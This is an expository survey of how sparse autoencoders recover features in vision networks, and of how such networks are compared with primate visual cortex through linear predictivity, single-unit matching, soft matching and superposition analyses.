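### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer stores its features as directions that mix many units, you need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this. It takes the activity *v* of a layer at one image position, computes a longer list of feature strengths *f*, and tries to rebuild the activity from them:

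$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{T}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=b+\sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training minimises

$$\|v-\hat v\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity so that only a few features are active at once, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Each *dᵢ* is the direction of one feature. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding did almost the same with pixels, but it searched for the best coefficients for each image, while an autoencoder computes them in one step.

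In the triangle example, an autoencoder with three features could use the three stored directions as both its encoder weights and its *dᵢ*. Each feature would then have one meaning, whereas each of the two units had several. But the autoencoder would produce the same errors as the triangle when two features appear together.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied the method to the first five layers of InceptionV1, using two to eight times as many features as units. The well-studied family of curve units in the fifth layer has no unit for some orientations. Gorton tested the autoencoder with drawn curves and found features for several of these orientations, which showed that the network represents those curves in combinations of units.

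The autoencoder also split up units that had seemed hard to interpret. Olah's group could not categorise one second-layer unit, but Gorton's autoencoder separated its activity into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. Gorton inspected photographs from ten levels of activity, to avoid judging features only by the images that activated them most. The study gives striking examples but does not report how many features were this clear.

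In deeper layers, Bozoukov used a variant that keeps the 32 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. He traced a chain in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in the seventh layer both feed a feature for animal faces in the eighth. That feature feeds others for fluffy white fur and dog legs in the ninth. The chain resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah's group had traced using units, but it comes from a part of the network where polysemantic units had made such tracing difficult.

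*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how similar the images that activate a unit or feature are, though in CLIP's vision transformer and not in a convolutional network. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, as judged by a second vision network, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit or feature strongly. The best original units scored 0.01 in every layer tested. The best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 0.86 even when there were only as many features as units, so the higher scores don't come just from having more features. In one such autoencoder, about 90 per cent of the features scored higher than the original units.

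The score also agrees fairly well with human judgement. When 71 people chose which of two sets of images looked more alike, the majority's choice matched the score 79 per cent of the time, and 93.5 per cent when the two scores were far apart. But the score measures how alike the images are, so a feature that responds only to a handful of nearly identical photographs would score very highly.

The autoencoder's cleaner features capture only part of the layer's activity. With 50 features active at once, the autoencoder reproduced 75 per cent of the variance in that activity. With 20 it reproduced 67 per cent, and with one, the setting that gave the cleanest features, 31 per cent. An explanation in terms of these features leaves out the rest, which the network may be using.

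### Different autoencoders, different features

In work on language models, Leask and colleagues objected in 2025 that different autoencoders find different features in the same network. If the list of features depends on the autoencoder's settings, you can't assume that any one list gives the network's real parts.

Gorton's results include a small example of this in vision. One fifth-layer unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton trained two more autoencoders with stricter penalties, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger.

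The settings changed how completely the autoencoder separated the two curves, and the lists moved steadily towards the answer a person would expect. This could be a reply to the objection, but it helps only if you already know the answer. With an unfamiliar feature, you can't tell whether a stricter penalty would split a mixture into its parts or break one feature into fragments.

Some autoencoders are designed on the assumption that no single level of detail is right. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, reconstructs the activity several times, first with a small set of features and then with larger sets that contain it. In the CLIP study, its best features were usually cleaner than those of an ordinary autoencoder of the same size, though its reconstructions were slightly worse. The method produces several lists of features but doesn't show which of them the network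 uses.

The difficulty comes from the meaning of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. Applying it to a given network would also require training a much larger one.

Steering, which means raising or lowering a feature and observing the output, partly checks whether the feature affects the output as its label suggests. In the CLIP study, the researchers connected the vision transformer to a language model. When they raised a single feature that responded to pencils, a love poem about a white image became one about pencils. When they lowered the feature for knives, the model stopped mentioning the knives in a photograph. Both features affected the output as their labels suggest, even if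 another autoencoder would have divided them differently.

### Functions that share every unit

You can also ask whether two functions of a network are separable without first listing all its features. Suppose one unit's activity is A + B and another's is A − B, where A and B serve different functions. Setting either unit to zero damages both functions. But half the sum of the two units is A and half their difference is B, so subtracting half the sum from each unit removes A and leaves B intact. This isn't superposition, because there are no more features than units.

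In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested for this kind of separation in trained networks. They looked for a matrix that divides a layer's activity into a part for an image's content (its objects and their layout), a part for its style (texture, colours and artistic rendering), and a remainder. They tried three types of matrix, each allowing more freedom than the last. A permutation can only sort units into groups, a rotation can mix them rigidly, and an invertible matrix can also stretch and skew.

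For training, they rendered 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. The program adjusted the matrix so that images with the same content lay close together in one part and images with the same style lay close together in the other. The test used 100 new photographs in 100 new styles, so each image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. For each image, they took the 99 nearest neighbours in each part. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style part, divided by the same share in the content part. The content ratio is the share of neighbours with the same content in the content part, divided by the same share in the style part. For both ratios, 1 means no separation.

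| Network | Permutation (style / content) | Rotation (style / content) | Invertible matrix (style / content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.4 / 1.1 | 3.5 / 1.6 | 9.9 / 3.7 |
| ConvNeXt Base | 0.9 / 1.7 | 7.4 / 3.4 | 15.3 / 10.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| Swin Base (a transformer) | 1.1 / 1.0 | 7.2 / 2.6 | 16.1 / 5.3 |

In VGG-19, ConvNeXt and Swin, sorting the units hardly separated content from style, while an invertible matrix separated them well. The ResNets were an exception at every size tested. Saha and colleagues suggest that these networks may store style in a form that a linear transformation can't easily separate.

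Controls on Swin Base tested whether a flexible enough matrix could produce a separation that isn't really there. With randomly shuffled labels, the ratios stayed close to 1 for all three types of matrix. The method also failed, as it should, to separate the content of handwritten-digit images from the digits' identity, because the content determines which digit it is. But some matrices stretched certain directions thousands of times more than others. Such a matrix can magnify differences that are tiny in the layer itself, and the test doesn't show that later layers use them.

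The vision experiment also measured which images lie near each other and didn't remove anything, but Saha and colleagues ran removal tests on small recurrent networks, which process their input over time. In networks that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a display, an invertible matrix gave a clean result.

| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
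| Motion part | 51% | 84% |
| Colour part | 85% | 56% |

Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so each removal nearly abolished one ability and spared the other. Neither sorting the units nor rotating them achieved this. Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal and the one that best predicted the colour signal. Removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore carry information without the network depending on that direction, which is a reason for caution about the content and style parts as well.

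Knowing that content and style occupy separate parts of a layer doesn't explain how the network computes either one, and you have to choose the two functions in advance. The result does matter for comparisons with the brain, because a search for one unit per neuron could miss a match between directions. Saha and colleagues used the two parts separately to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. The style part did better for V1 and V2, and the content part did better for higher areas involved in recognising objects.

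## What does it show when a network predicts the responses of neurons?

The most common way to compare a network with a brain is to predict brain activity from one of the network's layers, as Saha and colleagues did with their content and style parts. The usual score, linear predictivity, measures how well a weighted sum of the network's units predicts a neuron's responses to new images. Neuroscientists often treat a high score as a sign that the network works like the ventral stream. Whether they are right depends on which differences between a network and a brain would lower the score.

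### Fitting a neuron with a layer of units

Researchers show a few thousand images to a monkey and record each neuron's average response to each one. They run the same images through the network and store the activity of every unit in one layer. This gives a list *r*, with one response per image, and a table *X*, with one row per image and one column per unit. They set aside 10 or 20 per cent of the images for testing. On the rest, they find the weights *w*, one per unit, that minimise

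$$\|r-Xw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction *Xw*, summed over the images. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant *λ*. The second term is needed because a layer often has more units than there are images. With 4,096 units and 1,568 images, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the recorded responses exactly, including the noise, and most of them predict responses to new images badly. The penalty favours small weights, and researchers choose *λ* by testing several values using only the fitting images. This method is called ridge regression.

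With the weights fixed, the researchers predict each neuron's responses to the test images and correct the score for noise. They usually report the median or average score across neurons for the layer that best predicts a given brain area. The network itself doesn't change at any point.

### The first results

For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, using electrode arrays implanted in two macaques. The monkeys saw each of 5,760 images for a tenth of a second. The images showed objects in many positions, sizes and poses on unrelated backgrounds.

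The researchers first tested almost 6,000 small convolutional networks. Those that were better at categorising the objects also tended to predict IT better. The best of the networks selected for categorisation predicted IT as well as the networks selected directly for predicting IT.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network with four layers and optimised it for recognising objects, without using any neural data. Its top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, about twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7 per cent in V4, compared with 34.1 per cent for a model of V2. They also calculated how well object category alone could predict IT responses. These predictions were better than chance but worse than the network's, so the network had captured more than the categories.

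In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) used 1,960 of these images and averaged the responses over 47 showings. AlexNet and the network of Zeiler and Fergus predicted IT responses better than the four-layer network had, but even the better of the two failed to predict more than 40 per cent of the explainable variance.

Cadieu and colleagues also predicted the responses of the IT sites from the 128 V4 sites, about as accurately as from the networks. But V4 and the networks often did well at different IT sites. Across sites, the scores of the two best networks correlated at 0.96, while those of V4 and the network of Zeiler and Fergus correlated at only 0.48. The V4 sites were also much worse than the networks at telling the objects apart. Two predictors can therefore get similar overall scores while capturing different information.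 Cadieu and colleagues left open whether the networks and the brain use similar mechanisms.

### How high the scores are now

For a while, networks that were better at naming objects also predicted neural responses better. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), this lasted until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By then they explained about half the variance in IT, and more accurate networks have since done worse. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses a measure that covers only the activity relevant to a task. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to be less similar to V4 and IT, with a correlation of −0.70.

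A more controlled study found a plateau rather than a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, evaluated more than 600 networks, varying their size and the number of training images. They used Brain-Score, a public benchmark that includes recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. As training computation increased, the average neural score levelled off towards 0.48, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation after noise correction, but the networks' mistakes kept becoming more similar to those of primates.

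Newer recordings give higher scores. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports an average noise-corrected correlation of 0.80 for V1, V4 and IT in macaques that saw more than 22,000 photographs, or roughly 64 per cent of the explainable variance. But using more images to fit the weights raises the score even if the network stays the same, and this had the largest effect of everything the study varied. With enough training, networks of very different designs reached similar scores.

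The prediction score doesn't always distinguish brain areas either. In *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026), one layer of the network InceptionV3 gave the best predictions for both V1 and V4, at 0.81 and 0.79 of the noise ceiling, and deeper layers did not predict V4 any better. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared many networks with scans of people watching videos, and the usual scores hardly distinguished the networks. It then examined how similar each brain region is to all the others. This pattern of similarities was nearly the same from person to person, but even the top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce it.

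### Mixing all the units leaves the score unchanged

Linear predictivity has a limit that no amount of data removes. Suppose you replace a layer's units with mixtures of them by multiplying the table *X* by a rotation matrix *Q*. Each column of *XQ* is then a weighted sum of all the original units. A rotation satisfies *QQ*ᵀ = *I*, where *I* is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, so

$$Xw=(XQ)(Q^{T}w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|Q^{T}w\|^2=w^{T}QQ^{T}w=\|w\|^2$$

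For any weights *w* on the original units, the weights *Q*ᵀ*w* on the mixed units give the same prediction for every image and have the same penalty. Likewise, any weights on the mixed units have an equivalent on the original units. Ridge regression therefore makes the same predictions from both layers, and each neuron's score on the test images is identical.

For example, a layer might have one unit for cats and one for cars, and a neuron might respond exactly twice as strongly as the cat unit. The weights that predict the neuron are then (2, 0). If the units are replaced with (cat + car)/√2 and (cat − car)/√2, the weights become (√2, √2), and their squares still add up to 4. If an image gives the cat unit a value of 3 and the car unit a value of 1, the original layer predicts 2 × 3 = 6. The mixed units have the values 2.83 and 1.41, and √2 × 2.83 + √2 × 1.41 is also 6. Both layers get the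 same score, although only the original has a unit that matches the neuron perfectly.

When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of AlexNet, the number of distinct concepts its units detected fell by 80 per cent. The rotation would not change the layer's linear predictivity score, so a high score isn't evidence for or against single units resembling single neurons. It shows that a weighted sum of activity across the whole layer can predict the neuron's responses.

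The argument is exact for ridge regression. It would fail for a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which would be 2 for the original weights in the example and 2.83 for the mixed ones. Measures that pair units with neurons one by one also change under rotation. In practice, though, many researchers mix the units before fitting. Gokce and colleagues multiplied each layer by a random matrix before most of their fits to save computation, so in those fits the regression did not receive the activity of individual units.

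### Testing the score on networks with a known design

Nobody would build a randomly rotated network, so linear predictivity might still identify the right model from a list of realistic ones. You can't check this on a brain, because you don't know its design. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, therefore used a known network in place of a brain. They treated 3,000 units from one of its layers as recorded neurons and predicted the units' responses to 3,200 images from the layers of six candidate networks. Three candidates were convolutional, one was recurrent (its units also receive their own layer's earlier output), one was a vision transformer, and one was an MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches through fully connected layers.

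The conditions were better than in any real experiment, because the artificial units had no noise and one candidate always had the same design as the target, usually with different starting weights. That candidate scored highest for most layers, but for several layers of three of the targets, a network with a different design did. For example, the recurrent network CORnet-S best predicted some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, so anyone relying on the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 was recurrent. Han and colleagues point out that a 2019 study by Kar and others had argued for recurrence in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted its neurons better.

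They also asked whether the score can identify a network's broad type of design when the exact network isn't among the candidates. They used 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers to predict the responses of three target networks, and the two families' scores did not differ significantly for ten of the target layers. Identification worked better with natural photographs than with the texture and noise images that Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2.

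AlexNet also predicted recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, but the other networks got nearly the same scores on the monkey recordings. Han and colleagues think it more likely that the method is close to the limit of what it can distinguish than that AlexNet is an extremely good model of the brain. They recommend testing a model's wiring separately, and creating images to which two candidate designs would respond differently. For example, a fully connected network can show interactions between distant parts of an image, which a network with only local connections can't.

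### Replacing a layer with brain activity

Linear predictivity counts all of a neuron's repeatable activity equally, whether or not the brain uses it to recognise objects. Sexton and Love (2022) proposed a stricter test in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*. If a layer does the same job as a brain area, the rest of the network should still recognise the object when you replace the layer's activity with activity from that area.

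In one study, researchers fitted a linear map from brain activity to the activity of a layer in the network VGG-16. For images not used in the fitting, they used the map to convert brain activity into layer activity, put the result into that layer and ran the remaining layers. They did this with two sets of human brain scans and with recordings from V4 and IT in monkeys.

The usual comparisons match early areas with early layers and late areas with late layers, and Sexton and Love also found this pattern when they analysed the monkey recordings that way. They then tested how well the activity from each area drove the network to the right output. On this test, every area worked best in a late layer, even V1. They suggest that IT sends information about the object's category back to earlier areas. The timing in the monkeys fits this idea. When they measured firing rates, V4 activity first helped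 to predict later IT activity, but when they used their own test, IT first helped to predict V4.

Alternatively, early layers may be harder to replace because they contain far more detail than a few hundred electrodes or a brain scan can supply. A late layer might need little more than the category. Sexton and Love reply that a claim of correspondence requires data good enough to drive the layer. They also showed that VGG-16 tends to remove noise added to its early layers, and that their method can identify an early layer when the input is an image instead of brain activity.

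This result supports the claim that V1 signals contain some information about categories. It's weaker evidence that V1 works like a late layer, because any signal that contains the category should do well there, whatever its source. The translation is a linear map that can mix all the recorded signals, so the test compares an area with a layer, not individual neurons with individual units.

### Comparing a network with another animal

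Comparing a network with a brain requires deciding how much mixing of units to allow. Pairing each unit with one neuron is too strict, because even two healthy brains don't match neuron for neuron. The number of neurons in the human neocortex, for example, can differ by a factor of two between people. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding the strictest set of functions that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, and then allowing only those functions between a network and an animal.

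In a simulated population of AlexNets that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training images, ridge regression predicted one network's units only moderately well from the same layer in another. But the weighted sums that the units compute before applying an activation function, such as a rectifier, were almost linearly related between networks.

This happens because the activation function discards or compresses information. Suppose two neurons in animal A receive total inputs *u* and *v*, and a neuron in animal B receives *u* + *v*. With a rectifier, the inputs (2, −1) and (2, −3) both produce the responses (2, 0) in animal A, but animal B's neuron responds with 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. No function of animal A's responses can predict both. Thobani and colleagues used a smooth version of the rectifier, log(1 + *e*ᵘ), which compresses −1 and −3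 to 0.31 and 0.05 instead of turning both into 0. They consider it more realistic because noisy input sometimes makes a neuron fire even when its average input is below the threshold.

They could therefore undo the activation function, fit a linear map between its inputs in the two networks, and apply the function again. This method predicted the other network about as well as a flexible seven-layer network trained on a million images did. The result may also help explain why AlexNet predicted another AlexNet no better than it predicted a monkey's neurons.

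They also checked whether a method keeps different layers or areas apart. If *a* is the average difference between the responses of the same area in different animals, and *b* the average difference from other areas, the score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, for example, it is 0.67. In the simulated population, the method that took the activation function into account also did best on this score. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the method predicted responses in other mice better than ridge regression did. In human brain scans, it did no better, possibly because a scan averages over too many neurons. Thobani and colleagues conclude that a method can be both accurate and specific. They recommend predicting in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network, because this distinguished some networks that had looked alike.

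Their specificity score, though, measures whether a method can distinguish V4 from V1, which is easier than distinguishing two mechanisms for V4. They also compared only a few methods, including their own, and they acknowledge that their simulated networks may not differ from one another in the way animals do. The new method reduces the rotation problem but doesn't eliminate it. It should detect a mixture of a layer's outputs, because the activation function can't be undone unit by unit after such mixing, but it still allows any mixing of the inputs. Thobani and colleagues suggest that a better method would restrict this mixing, because single units and neurons do seem to have responses that recur across individuals.

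Other animals can also provide a standard for how high a score should be. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a complete model of the brain would have to match both behaviour and internal activity. The test is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's conversation can pass for a person's. To compare activity, you measure the distance between each pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model isn't systematically further from the animals than they are from each other.

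This changes how good the current scores look. If a model explains 45 per cent of a monkey's repeatable responses and another monkey explains 50, the model has 5 points left to gain, not 55. Feather and colleagues estimate that networks already reach about 90 per cent of the similarity between animals on the standard IT recordings, and they recommend moving to new benchmarks. The best models are still far below that level in the dorsomedial frontal cortex.

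With few animals, the statistical half of the test is very easy to pass. Two monkeys give at most two distances between animals and two between the model and an animal. Even if both model distances are larger than both animal distances, a rank test can't give a *p*-value below 1/6, so it can't reject the model at the usual threshold of 0.05. The result also depends on the measure of distance, which Feather and colleagues leave to the user. A model that passes with ridge regression would still pass after a random rotation of its units.

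### Why prediction is useful anyway

Poor predictions can rule out a network as a model of the neurons, even if good predictions leave many questions open. Yamins and colleagues could rule out many hierarchical networks, including several published models of the ventral stream, because those networks predicted IT responses poorly. They also found that networks that were better at categorisation tended to predict IT better, which suggests what IT might be for without describing what any single neuron does. They contrast this with the traditional approach of explaining each neuron by the shapes it prefers.

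Prediction also has practical uses. Linsley and colleagues mention developing devices and running simulated experiments, which are far cheaper than experiments on animals. According to *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), a model can guide the electrical stimulation of neurons to change what a primate does in a visual task. Sexton and Love suggest using their translation in brain-machine interfaces, because it also worked for categories they had left out of the fitting.

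All these uses depend on the predictions holding up outside the original data, and a good score on held-out images of the same kind doesn't guarantee that. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested this on a simulated zebrafish whose wiring was known. The models with the best test scores failed on new kinds of stimuli and did not recover the mechanism. Constraining the search for models with information about the circuit's structure made recovery possible. Yamins and colleagues had run a more limited check in monkeys. They fitted their network's weights on images of 32 objects and tested it on 32 others, and it still predicted which objects would produce similar activity across the IT sites.

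## Do single units in a network match single neurons?

To find out whether a unit behaves like a neuron, you have to compare the two directly, because a layer's linear predictivity score stays the same when you replace its units with mixtures of them. Physiologists often describe a neuron by fitting a simple model to its responses to a fixed set of stimuli, and you can do the same with a unit.

### Showing AlexNet the shapes used on V4

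Many V4 neurons respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on the outline of a shape, such as a sharp point at the upper left. In an earlier experiment on this tuning, physiologists recorded from 109 V4 neurons while macaques viewed 362 images, made from 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed the same images to AlexNet. The network has more than 1.5 million units, but most are copies of each other at different image positions, so the researchers needed to test only 22,096.

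For each unit they fitted the curvature model that physiologists use for V4:

$$R_i=k\,\max_j\left[\exp\Big(-\frac{(c_{ij}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)\exp\Big(-\frac{(a_{ij}-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\Big)\right]$$

*R*ᵢ is the response to shape *i*, and *k* scales it. Each piece *j* of the outline has a curvature *c*, from −1 for a sharp notch to +1 for a sharp point, and a direction *a* from the centre of the shape. The neuron prefers curvature *μ*c in direction *μ*a, and the two values of *σ* set how much deviation it tolerates. The response depends only on the piece that fits best.

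One unit in AlexNet's second layer responds most strongly to a sharp point towards the upper left, at 135 degrees, with a *σ*a of 23 degrees. The model predicts the full response to a shape with a single point exactly there. If the shape is turned by 45 degrees, the predicted response falls to exp(−45²/(2 × 23²)), or 15 per cent. The model's predictions correlated at 0.78 with the unit's real responses to the 362 shapes.

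From the second layer on, the model fitted AlexNet's units about as well as it fitted V4 neurons. The median correlation in each layer was a little above the V4 median of 0.48, though after correction for noise in the recordings, the V4 median was higher than every layer's. Much of this fit depends on training, since in a network with random weights only about 14 per cent of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none was fitted nearly as well as the best units of the trained network.

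V4 neurons also keep their preferences when shapes move within their receptive fields, but units in the early layers did this poorly. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the second-layer unit still responded at 87 per cent of its maximum strength, but its responses had almost no correlation with those at the centre, so it preferred different shapes in different places. Invariance to position increased with depth, and the median unit matched or exceeded the median V4 neuron only in the last four of the eight layers, from the fifth convolutional layer on. Convolution and pooling, which people often credit with this invariance, do not explain it alone, because the network with random weights had the same architecture and far less invariance.

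Pospisil and colleagues report distributions of scores rather than a count of matching units, because they set no cut-off for what counts as V4-like. Many units in the seventh layer scored higher than the average V4 neuron on both curvature fit and invariance, and a few approached the best V4 values. The best unit scored 0.77 and 0.91 respectively, where 1 is perfect. The highest V4 values were 0.80 and 0.97, from different neurons.

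When tested with photographs, however, the second-layer units with the best scores responded to lines and textures as readily as to the outlines of objects. In the third to fifth layers, high-scoring units more often responded to real boundaries, such as the lower edge of a pale dog's paw or the pointed tops of wolf ears and steeples. In the sixth and seventh layers, the most effective photograph activated the high-scoring units four to five times as strongly as the most effective shape did, and in the last layer more than eight times as strongly. Curvature is therefore only part of what those units respond to. Pospisil and colleagues consider the middle layers the best working models of curvature tuning in V4. They also ask whether V4 neurons might have extra preferences for texture or colour, which white shapes on a black background can't reveal.

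They then looked directly for the single unit that best predicted each V4 neuron, fitting on four fifths of the shapes and testing on the rest. The best unit predicted 53 of the 109 neurons better than the curvature model did and 56 worse, but only 21 of these differences were significant. The curvature model's median correlation in this test was 0.47, which is about 22 per cent of the variance before any correction for noise. For a typical neuron, the best of 22,096 units was about as good as a description with five parameters, and both left a lot unexplained. *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons* (Arend, Han and colleagues, 2018) also reported many one-to-one matches between units and neurons, as preliminary results.

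### Pairing up whole layers

One weakness of matching each neuron to its best unit is that a large enough layer will contain a good match for almost every neuron. Khosla and Williams (2023) give an example in *Soft Matching Distance*. Layers X and Y have three units each, and no unit in X correlates with any unit in Y. Layer Z has six units, which are copies of those in X and Y. If you match each unit in X and Y to its best partner in Z, both layers score 1, so you could wrongly conclude that X and Y are alike.

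One-to-one matching avoids this by using each unit only once. For two layers of equal size, you look for the pairing that makes the average correlation between partners as high as possible. The number of possible pairings is astronomical, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. The method doesn't work when the layers differ in size, as a network layer and a set of recorded neurons nearly always do, so Khosla and Williams generalised it to soft matching:

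$$s=\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit *i* of one layer and unit *j* of the other over the same images, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of unit *i* that goes to unit *j*. You divide each unit among partners in the other layer so that similar units go together as far as possible, with all units in a layer counting equally, and then take the average correlation. Khosla and Williams compare this to shipping goods from one set of warehouses to another as cheaply as possible, when every warehouse must send or receive its full quota.

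In the example, each unit in X holds a third of the total and each unit in Z can receive a sixth. Each unit in X can therefore send only half of its share to its copy in Z. The other half goes to units it doesn't resemble, so the score is 0.5. For layers of equal size, soft matching gives the same answer as one-to-one matching.

### Rotating the axes lowers the match

Mixing the units of a layer changes its soft-matching score but not its linear predictivity. For example, the cat and car units from the previous section can be mixed into (cat + car)/√2 and (cat − car)/√2. If the cat and car signals vary independently and by the same amount, each mixed unit's correlation with either original is only 0.71 in magnitude, so the soft-matching score between the original and mixed layers is 0.71 instead of 1.

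Khosla and Williams used this to test whether a network's axes are arbitrary. They took two networks trained to name objects in small photographs, rotated one network's activity in small steps towards a random mixture, and measured its match with the other network after each step. The match was highest with the original units and fell steadily as the rotation increased. If training fixed only the overall arrangement of images in a layer, and its alignment with the units were random, the rotation would have made no difference on average. The match fell in both early and late layers, and when the two networks differed in starting weights, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training images.

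So networks trained separately end up with partly the same units. Khosla and Williams suggest that the rectifier is responsible, because it acts on each unit individually. This explanation might also apply to the brain, where each neuron has its own threshold, but the rotation test compared networks only with each other.

The brain data were scans of four people who each saw the same 1,000 photographs three times. The study compared the second-to-last layer of four networks with three groups of high-level visual areas, of which only one, the ventral stream, supports object recognition. Linear predictivity gave similar scores to every pairing of network and brain areas. With soft matching, the two convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the two transformer-based networks did, and all four networks matched the ventral stream better than the other two groups of areas.

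That is closer to what most neuroscientists would expect, but it is only weak support for the measure, since a measure can fit expectations for the wrong reasons. Brain scans also can't show that a unit matches a single neuron, because they measure voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a huge number of neurons. A voxel matches a unit only if many neighbouring neurons have similar preferences.

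Some regions do seem to be organised this way, for instance those that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and networks have units that prefer the same categories. But a shared label such as "face" is poor evidence that a unit matches a region. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) found that these units lack the stable response profiles of the corresponding brain regions. It also used regression to predict those regions, once without these units and once with only these units, and concluded that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction.

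### The same features in different mixtures

A low matching score can also mislead, because a layer in superposition mixes features within units, and two systems could mix the same features in different ways. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how much this lowers the score.

Suppose one system has a unit *u* that responds only to feature *z*₁, while a unit *v* in the other system responds equally to three features:

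$$u=z_1,\qquad v=\frac{z_1+z_2+z_3}{\sqrt3}$$

If the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, then both units also have a variance of 1, and their correlation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\approx 0.58$$

A unit that mixes *n* features equally correlates with a single-feature unit at 1/√*n* at best, which is 0.5 for four features and 0.33 for nine. Units that mix the same number of features can also match poorly if they group them differently. If one system's units pair features 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other's pair 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the best-matched units share one feature out of two and correlate at 0.5. In all these cases both systems hold the same features, but an experimenter comparing units with neurons would see only a mediocre match.

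Longon and colleagues checked that this happens in trained networks by training pairs of small networks to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair differed only in their starting weights. When they compared units using only the features that both networks had stored, almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. When they used sparse autoencoders to separate the features and compared those instead of the units, the soft-matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units. It fell for the networks with 8 units, possibly because the two networks in each pair had stored different features.

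Even linear predictivity drops when features are in superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives this for regression and for two common measures of how similarly two systems treat pairs of images. If two systems each compress the same *n* features into *m* units with independent random mixtures, and *m* is much smaller than *n*, those two measures give about *m*/*n*. Two systems that each hold the same 1,000 features in 100 units would score about 0.1. Two systems that share only some of their features can score higher if they compress them less.

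How much this matters for brains depends on whether neurons mix features differently in each brain. Liu and colleagues themselves mention evidence that neurons often don't. Preferences like those of V1 complex cells and face-selective cells recur across individuals and species, which suggests that some features have dedicated neurons. Random mixtures are the worst case, and Khosla and Williams's rotation test shows that separately trained networks don't mix their features independently of each other.

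### What sparse features change

The true features of real networks are unknown, so Longon and colleagues could test their idea only indirectly. They trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks and pairs of vision transformers on the same labelled photographs, with different starting weights for each network in a pair. They then fitted a sparse autoencoder to a middle and a deep layer of each network, and compared the soft-matching scores of the units with those of the autoencoder features.

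Replacing units with sparse features raised the vision transformers' scores in both layers, more so in the deep one. In ResNet-50 it raised the score in the deep layer but lowered it in the middle one. Longon and colleagues suggest that units in middle layers may already be fairly cleanly separated, in which case the autoencoder's reconstruction errors lower the score more than its separation raises it.

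For the human brain they used regression instead of matching, because they had too little data to train a good autoencoder on the voxels. Regression needs separated features only in the network, because its weights can recombine them to fit each voxel. Four people had each seen 10,000 photographs three times in a scanner, and the regression predicted voxels in the higher ventral stream from a layer near the end of each network. Using sparse features in place of units raised the score by 13.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and 3.5 per cent for the vision transformer. These figures are for one participant, and the other three showed much the same pattern.

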